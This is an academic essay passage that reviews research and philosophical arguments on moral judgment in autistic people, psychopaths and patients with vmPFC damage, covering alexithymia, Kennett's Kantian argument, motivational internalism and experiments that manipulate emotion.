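Suppression can be real, but it can also easily arise by chance in a small sample. When two traits are closely related, few people are high on one and low on the other, and those few largely determine the estimates. Suppose that one autistic participant with unusually high alexithymia for his level of autistic traits happened to approve of several sacrifices. His answers alone could raise the estimate for alexithymia and lower the one for autistic traits. Chance can therefore sometimes produce large effects in opposite directions. The P values allow for this in principle,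 but five predictors are a lot for a sample of 15 people.

Patil and colleagues also fitted a more complicated model that included concern, distress, medication and a test of non-verbal reasoning. They chose the reasoning test after looking at the correlations, kept medication because it improved the fit, and left out perspective-taking because it made the fit worse. They tested each path only in the predicted direction, and the path from alexithymia to lower concern was still only marginally significant. The model accounted for 69.5% of the variation in the answers, but a model this complex can account for a lot of variation in 15 people even if it is wrong. They acknowledge that the sample was too small for it.

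So the cancelling is plausible, but their data don't establish it. A better test would recruit enough people for all four groups in the table above. If the effects do cancel, autistic people without alexithymia should approve of the fewest sacrifices, and non-autistic people with alexithymia should approve of the most.

Patil and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differ from those of Brewer and colleagues. The first, which could well be right, is that killing somebody, even in a story, stirs up more emotion than rating sentences. The second is that alexithymia scores among the autistic participants in the earlier study varied too little to reveal an effect. But scores varied even less in Patil and colleagues' own autistic group, with a standard deviation of 8.6 on a slightly shorter version of the scale.

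### Accidents and intentions

The alexithymia hypothesis is worst at explaining a different finding, that autistic adults judge accidental harm unusually harshly. For example, they would be less forgiving than other people of Grace, who mistook poison for sugar. Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues published evidence for this in 2011. Patil and colleagues cite four later studies that support the same general conclusion, some of them with children or teenagers, and one by Sandra Baez and colleagues that doesn't.

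Alexithymia can't easily explain why autistic people would judge accidental harm more harshly, because it seems to have the opposite effect. Brewer and colleagues cite research in which people with more alexithymia judged accidental harm more permissible. Since about half of autistic people have alexithymia, we would expect an autistic group to be more lenient than average. If autistic people are harsher anyway, something else must be responsible, and alexithymia may even be making the difference smaller.

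The usual explanation is that autistic people have trouble working out or keeping in mind what Grace believed. Her friend's death upsets them as it would anyone, but they don't grasp her innocent intention well enough for it to offset that reaction. On this account, they judge her harshly because their emotional response is normal but their cognitive empathy is reduced. The Wisconsin psychopaths' leniency about accidents, if real, would fit the reverse combination of reduced emotion and normal cognitive empathy.

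If autistic people give too little weight to intentions, they should also be too lenient about failed attempts at murder, where only the intention is wrong. Patil and colleagues mention only the harsh verdicts about accidents. If autistic people judged failed attempts normally, their harsh verdicts about accidents would need another explanation, perhaps a stricter view of carelessness. An autistic participant might understand that Grace thought the poison was sugar and still think she should have checked.

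Difficulty with intentions would also explain why autistic people often judge normally. Autistic children and adults mostly distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they judge deliberate harm much as other people do. In those cases the intention and the outcome are both bad, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. Brewer's statements also required little mind-reading, which may be why autism had no overall effect on the ratings.

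In *Morality in autism spectrum disorder*, Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2019) found 29 studies of autistic people's moral decisions and described the findings as diverse. They say most research has assumed that morality develops from an everyday understanding of other people's minds. Researchers who assume this will tend to look for a deficit, and Dempsey and colleagues suggest trying a framework that doesn't presuppose one. For example, someone who judges an accident unusually strictly isn't obviously making a mistake.

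### Less feeling, or feeling that people can't identify or don't use?

Suppose Tom hears a colleague make a cruel joke and sees nothing wrong with it. He may feel nothing, or his stomach may tighten and he may mistake this for hunger, or he may know he is disgusted but consider only whether the joke breaks an office rule. A sentimentalist and a rationalist would interpret these cases differently, but an alexithymia questionnaire doesn't distinguish between them.

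Alexithymia may come in two forms. *The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition* distinguishes type 1, in which people react less to emotional events and struggle to describe their feelings, from type 2, in which they react normally but can't interpret the reaction. Kinnaird and colleagues describe a study of autistic and non-autistic people, and its results fit both types. People with more alexithymia had weaker skin-conductance responses, which suggests they felt less. Their reports of their own arousal also matched their bodies' responses less closely, which suggests they misread what they did feel.

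It seems unlikely that autistic people in general simply lack feeling. The autistic participants in Vienna reported more arousal than the comparison group, and they could do so without having to name an emotion. But they found even the dull scenarios arousing, so some of that arousal may have been stress about being tested.

*Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* interprets Brewer and colleagues' results to mean that autistic participants had feelings but did not use this emotional information to make their moral judgments. The results don't quite show that, because Brewer and colleagues measured which emotion people said a statement gave them, and an emotion can influence a rating even if the person can't name it. Their measure also counted any unusual answer as an error, so someone who correctly reported that "I never wash my hands" made him angry, not disgusted, would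 lose points.

The Vienna study provides some evidence against the interpretation that autistic people ignore their feelings. Autistic participants who reported more concern for other people were less willing to sacrifice someone (a correlation of −0.57, P = 0.03), while the comparison group showed almost no link. However, this is one correlation among many in a very small group.

Some evidence also supports the idea that autistic people rely on rules. They tend to justify their moral judgments by citing rules, while non-autistic people more often mention the victim's suffering. Patil and colleagues add that autistic participants who did better on the non-verbal reasoning test were less willing to sacrifice anyone, though this wasn't quite significant (P = 0.085). They think these participants used their intelligence to apply a rule against harming people. However, higher vocabulary scores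 were associated with fewer sacrifices in both groups, which doesn't suggest a strategy specific to autism. People may also cite a rule because it is easier to explain than a feeling, especially if they have alexithymia.

The strongest result in this research may be that non-autistic people's ratings depended heavily on whether they chose the usual emotion for each statement. A natural explanation is that they used their own reactions as evidence of how others would react. If "I could easily hurt you" would frighten me, it will probably frighten my neighbour, so I shouldn't say it to him. Someone who can't identify his fear would lack that evidence. Rationalists can accept that emotion helps moral judgment by providing such evidence.

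Researchers could test this by telling participants how each listener would feel and then asking them to rate the remarks again. If people with alexithymia now gave the usual answers, they had probably not known how the listener would feel. If they knew that a remark would terrify someone and still thought it acceptable, a lack of concern would be a more likely explanation. Measuring skin conductance during the test would help show whether they had reacted to the remark without knowing it.

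## Does autistic moral agency show that morality does not depend on empathy?

Many autistic people try hard to do the right thing even though they find other people difficult to read. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett took this as evidence for a Kantian account of moral agency, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She was arguing against the Humean view that this capacity depends on empathy. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, restates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

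1. Psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy.
2. Psychopaths are amoral, but many autistic people are not.
3. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral, and people can be moral agents without empathy.
4. Autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack. They work out how they ought to behave, and then do it because they ought to.
5. So reverence for reason is the core of moral agency, and empathy isn't.

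A single moral agent without empathy would prove that moral agents don't need it, so the second half of step 3 doesn't depend on psychopaths. Psychopaths matter because Kennett also wants to explain what they lack. They must lack moral concern more than the ability to reach ordinary verdicts, since their verdicts seem to differ only slightly from other people's. *Autism and Sociopathy*, a set of lecture notes (Holton, 2009), lists two possibilities. Psychopaths and autistic people might understand morality equally well but differ in motivation, or only autistic people might really understand it.

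### Grandin's videotapes and Sinclair's stranger

Some of Kennett's evidence comes from autistic people's accounts of themselves. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she predicts what people will do by replaying a mental library of "videotapes" of past behaviour and working out how someone in a similar situation is likely to act. Kennett calls this method "cold" because it relies on intellect and makes no essential use of emotion.

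Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, once met a person who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but did not know what. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair acted out of a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

As Bollard points out, we don't know Sinclair's motive. Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when somebody cries, or to make the person feel better. Kant would give moral credit only for acting from duty. Grandin's videotapes are even weaker evidence of reverence for reason, because a con man could use the same method to choose his victims.

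### Autistic children and a boy who cries over a cookie

In 1996 James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to two groups of autistic children. One group had passed "false belief" tests, which check whether a child understands that somebody can believe something untrue, and the other had failed them. Both groups distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so children seem able to do this even if they are very bad at working out what other people think.

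Blair thought that autistic children still react to other people's distress, and his account of how children learn morality doesn't require them to take anyone's perspective. So he didn't conclude that emotion was unnecessary. The finding supports Kennett's argument against one kind of Humean, but it also fits Blair's theory that moral development depends on emotion.

In *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006) tested whether the children were making moral judgments or just calling an act bad whenever it made somebody cry. They told three kinds of story to 17 autistic children, who were about twelve on average but had the vocabulary of five-year-olds, and to 15 non-autistic children aged four or five. None of the autistic children had passed both false-belief tests.

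In the moral story, Catherine pulls Sally's hair and Sally cries. In the conventional story, Johnny wears pyjamas to school. In the "cry baby" story, James and Tammy each have a cookie, but James wants both and bursts into tears when Tammy eats hers.

Neither group condemned Tammy. The teacher had said that anybody could eat their own cookie, but her permission doesn't explain this result. When the children imagined that the teacher also allowed hair-pulling, both groups still rejected it roughly 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for wearing pyjamas. The children seem to have considered whether James had any right to be upset. Leslie and colleagues conclude that the children were reasoning morally, though perhaps not consciously.

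The evidence for the moral/conventional distinction was less clear. In both groups, permission made hair-pulling and wearing pyjamas more acceptable by about the same amount, whereas under Turiel's theory it should matter much more for pyjamas. Only seven of the autistic children heard a second set of stories, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum*, suggest that autistic children may do well on such tasks by considering an act's consequences instead of what the person had in mind. That would explain their judgments about the hair-pulling, but not about the cookie, because James's tears were a bad consequence too. To judge the cookie case as they did, the children needed at least some idea of who was entitled to what.

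The study is good evidence that a reaction to distress isn't enough for these judgments, but the reaction may still be necessary. A child might notice the tears, feel bad about them, and only then ask whether anybody did something wrong. The stories also mentioned the crying explicitly, so the children didn't have to guess how Sally felt.

### Why do autistic adults say that hitting is wrong?

Zalla, Barlassina and colleagues (2011), in *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders*, gave 20 autistic and 33 non-autistic French adults Nichols's stories, including the one about the dinner guest who spits in his water, and asked them to explain their judgments. The groups didn't differ significantly in which acts they considered wrong, or in whether they thought permission would make those acts acceptable. They did differ in some of their ratings and in the reasons they gave.

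| | Autistic adults | Non-autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of moral wrongs (maximum 14) | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Seriousness of disgusting acts | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Seriousness of conventional breaches | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Moral wrongs explained by someone's welfare or by fairness | 37% | 77% |
| Moral wrongs explained by a rule | 43% | 11% |

The explanations seem to support Kennett, but they are ambiguous. A man who says that hitting is wrong because it's against the rules sounds guided by principle rather than sympathy. But he also says that hitting would still be wrong if somebody in charge allowed it, so he can't mean only that a rule exists. He might mean a moral rule that no teacher can cancel, as a Kantian would expect. Or he might cite the rule only because it is easier to explain than a feeling. According to *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, autistic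 children asked to justify a moral judgment have often just repeated the story or given a short, concrete answer, which suggests that explaining a judgment may be a separate difficulty from making one.

Zalla and colleagues propose that affective empathy lets autistic adults distinguish hitting and spitting from breaches of convention, but that they would need better cognitive empathy to see that hitting is worse than spitting. In support, they report that autistic participants who were worse at understanding false beliefs in stories about social blunders tended to rate transgressions as more serious (r = −0.50). Among non-autistic participants, those who were better at understanding false beliefs tended to give the more serious ratings (r = 0.46).

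This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure what participants felt about the six transgressions. The autistic group rated the moral wrongs as slightly more serious than the disgusting acts, and with 20 people a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

### Do psychopaths and autistic people lack the same thing?

The most common reply to Kennett is that step 1 uses "empathy" in two senses. Psychopathy mainly reduces affective empathy, while autism mainly reduces cognitive empathy. If the two groups' deficits differ, comparing them doesn't hold empathy constant, and the difference in empathy might explain why only psychopaths are amoral.

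Kennett's definition of empathy hides this possibility. She describes empathy as imagining oneself in another person's place and catching their emotion as a result, which implies that anyone who can't do the imagining won't catch the emotion either. Bollard objects that people often respond to other people's feelings without having to imagine them. In one experiment, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who noticed responded with emotion and tried to comfort the parent as often as the others. Sacks found Grandin deeply affected when he told her about a young man with Tourette's syndrome who had badly injured himself.

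Bollard therefore accepts Sinclair's own description of the problem, "not understanding rather than not caring". For example, on a family trip to a Mexican border town, an autistic 14-year-old called Jerry walked ten miles back to the hotel without telling anyone, and his family searched for him all day. He might have cared very much about not frightening his parents, but he hadn't realised that they would worry.

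Bollard goes too far in saying that the evidence definitively separates the two deficits, since studies of affective empathy in autism have produced conflicting results and psychopaths also have some trouble reading people. Leslie and colleagues even cite research by the team that ran the toy-hammer experiment as evidence that autistic children show little affective empathy. But Kennett's argument requires autistic people and psychopaths to share a deficit, and the evidence doesn't establish that they do.

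In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith also question whether autism challenges Hume. They distinguish an egocentric stance, which represents other people by their relation to oneself, from an allocentric stance, which represents them independently of oneself, as a map shows streets regardless of where the reader is standing. Someone who found it hard to connect the two might know that broken promises hurt people but not see that he has just hurt his sister by breaking a promise to her. He would have moral knowledge and feelings for his sister but have trouble connecting them. The distinction is useful mainly for making predictions and doesn't show how strongly autistic people feel.

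### Which Humean views survive?

Kennett's argument is strongest against the view that people can't be moral agents unless they imagine how things look and feel to others, as the golden rule seems to require. Autistic people who do this badly but still care about right and wrong are a serious problem for that view, as are the children who failed the false-belief tests but judged hair-pulling much as other children did. Imagining other people's perspectives may still improve moral judgment, especially about things like jokes and secrets, where the harm isn't obvious.

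A Humean can say instead that moral agents have to be moved by other people's distress when they notice it. Kennett's argument doesn't refute this view, because nobody has shown that autistic people lack this response. She would need examples of autistic people who notice that someone is suffering, feel nothing for them, and still judge and act well. There may be such people, but Grandin and Sinclair don't seem to be among them.

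Many sentimentalists think moral judgment requires emotion but not empathy. For Prinz, a disposition to get angry at thieves would be enough for judging that theft is wrong. A woman who is furious with queue-jumpers has a moral emotion even if she can't guess how the people behind her feel. Kennett's argument does little to undermine this kind of sentimentalism.

McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, uses a similar idea to argue that Kennett's evidence points to a role for emotion in moral agency. She thinks people have several sources of moral concern, including sympathy for others and a need to find order in the world. She suggests that the need for order is especially strong in autistic people and helps explain their devotion to rules. If so, reverence for reason is itself a kind of passion.

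A Kantian can reply that Kant called respect for the moral law a feeling that reason produces. The dispute is then about whether the feeling or the reasoning comes first, and autistic people's behaviour can't settle that. McGeer also has to explain why someone with a passion for order would care about kindness or honesty as well as train timetables. Sympathy is an obvious explanation, but Kennett wanted to account for moral agency without it.

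Bollard tries to combine the two traditions. Kant thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, for example by visiting sickrooms, and Bollard suggests that affective empathy helps people notice when somebody needs help. This is sensible, but it concedes much of Kennett's position. If empathy matters because it provides information, another source of that information, such as Grandin's videotapes, could replace it.

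The evidence that autistic people are especially rational is also mixed. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* describes an experiment in which young people judged which of two children was better or worse. The autistic participants relied more consistently on what each child had done, while the others also considered the child's character. The paper treats this consistency as a sign of more rational judgment, but character can be relevant to which child is better or worse. The paper's main finding about reasoning in general, reflected in its title, is that the groups differ in how they see their own reasoning but not in how well they reason. Kennett could answer that a person can revere reason without being unusually good at it.

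### Rules, honesty and blame

Some autistic adults say that being autistic makes them more honest and loyal, and that they have more empathy for animals and other autistic people than for non-autistic people. In 2012 Pier Jaarsma, Petra Gelhaus and Stellan Welin discussed autistic honesty in light of two ethical theories. A Kantian should admire someone who won't lie about a friend's ugly curtains. A care ethicist, who gives more weight to relationships and other people's needs, might recommend teaching that person when to tell a kind lie. Someone who needs to be taught this isn't obviously a worse moral agent than someone who doesn't.

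Other philosophers doubt that following rules amounts to moral agency. In 2018, a speaker at Autscape, a conference run by and for autistic people, discussed David Shoemaker's suggestion, which draws on McGeer, that autistic people may care less about doing right than about obeying whatever rules they have learned. According to the speaker, Shoemaker concludes that they aren't accountable for their actions. The speaker thought this seemed wrong, and the experiments offer some support for this view. People who cared only about obeying the rules should accept hair-pulling once the teacher allows it, but most of the autistic participants didn't. Shoemaker could answer that they had learned a rule with no exceptions, but plenty of non-autistic people learned that rule too.

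If many autistic people are responsible for what they do, some theories of responsibility are too narrow. Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation, in which others respond to a wrongdoer's act with blame and the wrongdoer may reply with an excuse or an apology. In *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Nathan Stout objects that some autistic people seem to meet the general conditions for responsibility but can't take part in such an exchange.

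Field (2021), in *Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, makes a related complaint about theories that base praise and blame on whether people respond to the features that make an act right or wrong, such as the unkindness of an insult. She argues that these theories handle neuroatypical people badly, and that we should appraise people by what we can reasonably expect of them. An autistic man who doesn't realise that a remark is insulting could then deserve less blame for making it while still being a member of the moral community.

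### Autistic people as a test case

Some philosophers have drawn much harsher conclusions than Kennett. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Deborah Barnbaum argues that autistic people wholly lack moral capacity and fall outside the moral community. The article's autistic author also criticises milder versions of this view, including Stout's claim that autistic people have trouble with the finer points of moral judgment.

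The question in the title is fair to ask of anyone who thinks moral agents must understand other people well. If Milton is right about the double empathy problem, non-autistic people often misread autistic people too. A manager might mistake an autistic employee's flat voice for insolence and punish him for it. We might call the manager unfair or careless, but we would still consider him a moral agent.

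The argument also relies on a few famous autobiographies. Kennett limits her argument to "high-functioning" autistic people, and Grandin and Sinclair are unusually articulate, so even a perfect reading of their words would tell us little about autistic people who can't speak or who have an intellectual disability. Sinclair's account is also weak evidence for step 1, because in describing the problem as "not understanding rather than not caring", Sinclair denies that autistic people lack the kind of empathy that psychopaths lack.

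## Do these deficits show that emotion is part of moral judgment, a cause of it or a condition for learning it?

People in the four groups reach mostly the same moral verdicts as other people, and most of the differences are modest. These findings have different implications for whether emotion is part of moral judgment, a cause of it or a condition for learning it.

### Is emotion part of the judgment?

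Jesse Prinz makes the boldest claim, that to believe an act is wrong is to be disposed to feel bad about it. Larsen recounts a thought experiment Prinz uses to support it. Mary, who grew up alone and without moral feelings, reads the classics of moral philosophy until she can explain what a utilitarian or a Kantian would condemn. Prinz thinks she won't truly believe that killing is wrong until the idea of killing somebody disturbs her.

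Many people will share this intuition, but besides lacking moral feelings, Mary has never had a friend. She might therefore fail to understand what is wrong with betraying one even if her emotions were normal.

Ordinary verdicts from psychopaths or brain-damaged patients don't refute Prinz, because a weak disposition to feel bad is still a disposition. To refute him, researchers would need someone who didn't react even to a real wrong in front of him, and whose verdicts were his own. The second condition is harder to establish. To test it, researchers could describe a wrong so new that he couldn't have heard anyone's opinion of it, such as a company secretly recording what people say to their dying relatives, and then change one fact at a time to see whether his verdict changed when it should. Someone who was only repeating other people's opinions would soon make mistakes.

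If the patient did well, Prinz could still deny that the patient truly believed his own verdicts. But that would be a decision about how to use the word "believe", and no patient's results could prove it wrong.

Larsen's version of sentimentalism is easier to test because it predicts differences of degree. He suggests that people want to outlaw acts that arouse them beyond some threshold. Putting blue ink in somebody's shampoo is wrong, but few people want a law against it. Suppose a typical woman's reactions to wrongs range from 0 to 10, and she wants to outlaw anything above 4. If a psychopath has the same threshold but his reactions are half as strong, he will want to outlaw only the acts that score above 8 for her. They would agree that the ink, a burglary and a murder are all wrong, but might disagree about whether burglary should be a crime.

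However, a man who has always had weak reactions may also have a lower threshold. If his is 2, he and the woman will want the same laws. Larsen raises a similar worry, that psychopaths may feel less about everything and still describe the differences between wrongs as other people do. He adds that the PCL-R selects too mixed a group for his purpose, so researchers would first have to find people whose emotions are all shallow, if there are any. These cautions are sensible, but they mean the theory is still untested.

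Prinz also relies on experiments with healthy people. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked participants whether it was wrong to cook and eat a piece of human flesh that somebody had donated for research and the laboratory no longer needed. Participants generally said yes, but many couldn't explain why. Prinz takes this as evidence that emotion is enough for a moral judgment. But in 2015 Edward Royzman and two colleagues examined a similar story about incest and found that many people didn't believe the assurance that nobody would be harmed, so they did have a reason for their verdict.

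In a 2005 experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised students to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, such as "often". Some of them then condemned a student representative who was described only as often picking discussion topics that would interest both professors and students.

In *Metaethics and emotions research*, a reply to Prinz, Jones (2006) argues that this doesn't show what Prinz needs. She says we can credit the students with moral concepts only if they would take back their verdict on learning that hypnosis fully explained it. Genuine moral judgments respond to reasons, and a pang of disgust alone doesn't. That seems right about the student representative, since hardly anyone who had heard the explanation would still insist that he had done wrong.

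Jones thinks the evidence fits non-sentimentalist theories and neosentimentalism just as well. According to neosentimentalism, to judge an act wrong is to judge that an emotion such as guilt or anger would be a *fitting* response to it. A woman numb with grief can judge that a swindler deserves her anger even if she can't feel any. A psychopath might be able to do the same, provided he had enough experience of anger to understand what it is. Neosentimentalism can therefore easily accommodate ordinary verdicts from people with weak emotions, but it gives little reason to expect unusual ones.

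Tovar Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the emotional grammar of psychopaths*, suggests that psychopaths have different moral emotions, not just fewer. He calls their attitude "indolent sympathy", meaning that they understand other people well but respond with a kind of negative empathy. This would let them give acceptable verdicts and act strategically without caring. On this theory, psychopaths have an alien morality rather than none. But if they can fake the usual verdicts, studies of their verdicts can hardly test the theory. The evidence that they understand other people well is also weaker than he assumes.

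All these theories treat moral judgment as one kind of thing, but Sackris denies that it is. He points out that scientists have linked psychopathy to the amygdala, the frontal lobes, the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves, and several other areas. In 2022 Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs combined 25 brain-scanning studies of psychopaths and reproduced none of the findings of an earlier meta-analysis, although the two analyses shared 16 publications.

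Such disagreement may only mean that the methods are unreliable, so it is weak evidence that moral judgments differ in kind. There are simpler reasons to think they do. Seeing that a joke was cruel requires some sense of how the victim felt, while working out whether a tax rule is fair may require arithmetic. Emotion could be part of the first judgment and not the second. If so, Prinz and his rationalist opponents may each be right about some moral judgments.

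### Does judging an act wrong always motivate?

Motivational internalists think that judging an act right brings some motivation to do it, though other motives can outweigh that motivation. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, someone may lie about having prior commitments but still has some motivation to do what she judges right.

Internalism matters here because emotion is an obvious candidate for explaining why moral judgments motivate people. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that if internalism is true, we need emotion to explain why moral thoughts dispose people to act. Kantians disagree because they think recognising a reason can move a person by itself. So proving internalism wouldn't establish that emotion is part of moral judgment, but refuting it would remove one argument for that view.

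In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argued that patients with vmPFC damage refute internalism unless it is weakened so much that it stops being interesting. Michael Smith's weaker version, for example, says that a person who judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. A patient who felt no motivation would then count as irrational, not as a counterexample. Smith could fairly reply that a claim about what rationality requires is interesting even if evidence from patients can't test it, but most internalists also want to make claims about real people.

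Roskies thinks that real patients with ventromedial frontal damage sincerely judge acts right or wrong but feel no motivation to act on those judgments. The philosopher Michael Cholbi agrees that they understand moral concepts and reason normally, but doubts that they have moral beliefs. He suggests that they might only reason hypothetically. A patient could work out that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that such a patient couldn't say whether selling human beings is wrong, because that requires at least one unconditional moral belief.

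Cholbi also argues that people who can't tell what others believe can't reliably tell what they believe themselves. Roskies objects that Pierre de Fermat knew that he believed his famous theorem, although he would have had no grounds for thinking that anyone else did. The patients also pass ordinary false-belief tests, but they have trouble with stories about social blunders, which require them to work out what the people involved feel as well as what they believe.

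Cholbi's remaining argument is that the patients' behaviour and flat emotions are better evidence of their moral beliefs than what they say. Roskies replies that this assumes what he has to prove. If we credit people with a moral belief only when it motivates them, internalism becomes true by definition.

She wins most of this exchange. When she wrote, it was reasonable to assume that these patients answer moral questions as other people do. A year later, Koenigs and his colleagues found that they answer differently in high-conflict dilemmas. Her argument still holds, because it requires only that the patients make some moral judgments sincerely but without motivation, and their opinion of slavery would be enough.

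The evidence that they lack motivation is weaker, and consists mainly of their flat bodily responses and disastrous decisions. But in a 1990 study by Antonio Damasio and two colleagues, patients who hardly responded to disturbing pictures when they only looked at them responded normally when they had to describe them. And the decisions that ruined the life of EVR, the professional who had a tumour at 35, were about business and marriage. People injured as adults rarely steal or become violent, so they are poor examples of people whose moral judgments fail to motivate them.

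In their reply to Roskies, Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that internalism is about the judgments people make on the spot about what they themselves should do, while the patients had mostly answered questions about imaginary situations. Damasio reported that EVR, after listing many sensible options in a laboratory task, said he still wouldn't know what to do. If he never decided what he ought to do, he made no judgment that could have failed to motivate him.

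This is a good reply to Roskies, but it requires Kennett and Fine to give up much of internalism. Many internalists also think that a person who sincerely says that slavery is wrong must be at least a little put off by it, even when she has no decision to make about it.

Psychopaths look like better counterexamples, because they do steal and hurt people. Internalists usually reply that psychopaths make moral judgments only in the inverted-commas sense, meaning that they report what other people call wrong. Kennett and Fine also question whether psychopaths have moral concepts at all, but much of the support for this doubt came from Blair's 1995 study.

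In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong offers newer evidence for the inverted-commas reading. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a task in which a word such as "murder" appears just before something they have to evaluate. Words for moral wrongs automatically set off negative responses in prisoners low in psychopathy. In prisoners high in psychopathy, these responses were much weaker or absent, although these prisoners responded normally to unpleasant nonmoral things. The responses came in under a second, so the prisoners are very unlikely to have faked the results. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them.

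That is a stronger conclusion than the one Sinnott-Armstrong reached with Aharoni and Kiehl in the forced-choice study, though he could say that the earlier task tested knowledge and this one tests appreciation. The result also doesn't fit Larsen's theory very well, because generally shallow emotions should have weakened the responses to other unpleasant things too. But Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't say how many prisoners took part or how large the difference was.

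His comparison with racial bias also suggests a different interpretation, that a man could sincerely believe murder is wrong without flinching at the word. Many people sincerely believe in racial equality and still have biased reactions they can't control, and we don't usually say that they believe in equality only in inverted commas. In 2018 Daryl Cameron and colleagues reported that patients with vmPFC damage were also impaired on a test of quick moral reactions. Those patients had learned morality in the ordinary way. If failing such a test meant that a person was only reporting other people's opinions, the patients must have stopped holding their own after the injury. It seems more likely that the tests measure how strongly people react.

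To find out what people ordinarily mean by understanding that something is wrong, Shaun Nichols asked students about two imaginary men who feel nothing about hurting others. One is a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. The other is a mathematician who never hurts anybody, purely because he thinks it irrational. Most students said that the killer really understood that hurting people is wrong, and most said that the mathematician didn't.

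The student poll is a problem for Smith's claim that the link between moral judgment and motivation is part of the ordinary concept, although a poll can't settle a philosophical dispute. The answer about the mathematician is also awkward for rationalists, because he does what they think a person should do when reason forbids something.

Victor Kumar noticed that both sides tend to choose a criterion for moral judgment that gives them the answer they want. Internalists look for motivation and conclude that psychopaths don't make moral judgments because they lack it, while their opponents conclude that psychopaths do because they give correct answers. In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Kumar proposes to treat moral judgment as a natural kind, like a chemical substance or a species, and to use psychology to find out which features go together in ordinary cases. Drawing these features from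 research on the moral/conventional task, he concludes that psychopaths have an impaired ability to make moral judgments. He argues that they aren't clear counterexamples to internalism, but that internalism can't explain their deficits either.

Kumar's method is the best available, because neither side can win by choosing a definition. His result is less secure, since it is no longer clear that psychopaths have much trouble with the moral/conventional task. By the same criterion, the later studies might well show that most psychopaths make moral judgments. Internalists would then have to show that these people have at least some motivation to act on those judgments, and nobody has tested that directly.

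### Does emotion produce the verdict?

Haidt's theory that most moral judgments begin with a flash of affect is a causal claim, and someone could accept it without thinking that emotion is part of the judgment. Some of the best evidence for this causal claim comes from vmPFC patients' unusual judgments about high-conflict dilemmas and attempted murders.

But emotion might come after the judgment. In 2009 Bryce Huebner, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser argued that people first work out who caused what and who intended it, and judge the act on that basis. On their view, anger or guilt usually follows the judgment and mainly motivates people to act. Brain scans can't easily rule this out, because they measure blood flow over several seconds, and a person can think "that's wrong" and get angry in less than one. So the scans Prinz cites, in which regions linked to emotion are active during moral judgment,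 don't show which came first.

If emotion only followed the verdict, though, impairing it should not change verdicts, and vmPFC damage does change them. Huebner and his colleagues could answer that the damage also disrupts the analysis. That is possible for the high-conflict dilemmas, since patients may be bad at picturing the scene. It is less convincing for the failed murders, because the patients did take some account of what the poisoner believed. Emotion may also affect what people notice, which would make it an indirect cause of the verdict. For example, someone upset by the victim's face will spend longer thinking about the victim.

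Lesions are a crude way to study causes because they damage many things at once, so experimenters have tried to change healthy people's emotions briefly. In one set of experiments, published in 2008, Simone Schnall and her colleagues had people answer moral questions in a room that smelled of fart spray or at a filthy desk. Disgust made verdicts harsher, mainly among people who said they paid close attention to their own bodies.

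Later evidence casts doubt on this research. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis combined 50 published and unpublished studies. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation, so a disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen person who wasn't disgusted only about 53% of the time. The effect was larger when researchers used tastes or smells to induce disgust. But when Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias, the overall effect disappeared (−0.01).

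Even the results for taste haven't held up well. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and those given the bitter drink made harsher moral judgments. Eleven research groups repeated the experiment with more than 1,100 people and reported in 2020 that they didn't find the large effect of the original study.

These failures count against the idea that any passing disgust makes people more moralistic. They count much less against the claim that emotion causes moral judgment, because the smell had nothing to do with the acts people were judging. The horror that might stop someone from pushing the man off the footbridge is a response to the act itself, so she could take it seriously even if she discounted a bad smell as irrelevant.

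Amusement seems to work a little better than disgust at changing moral judgments. In 2006 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed some people a comedy sketch and others a dull documentary, then asked them about pushing someone off the footbridge. Roughly a quarter of those who watched the comedy approved of the push, compared with under a tenth of the others. The clip made no detectable difference to the milder switch case. We would expect this pattern if amusement offsets horror, but only a handful of people account for the difference.

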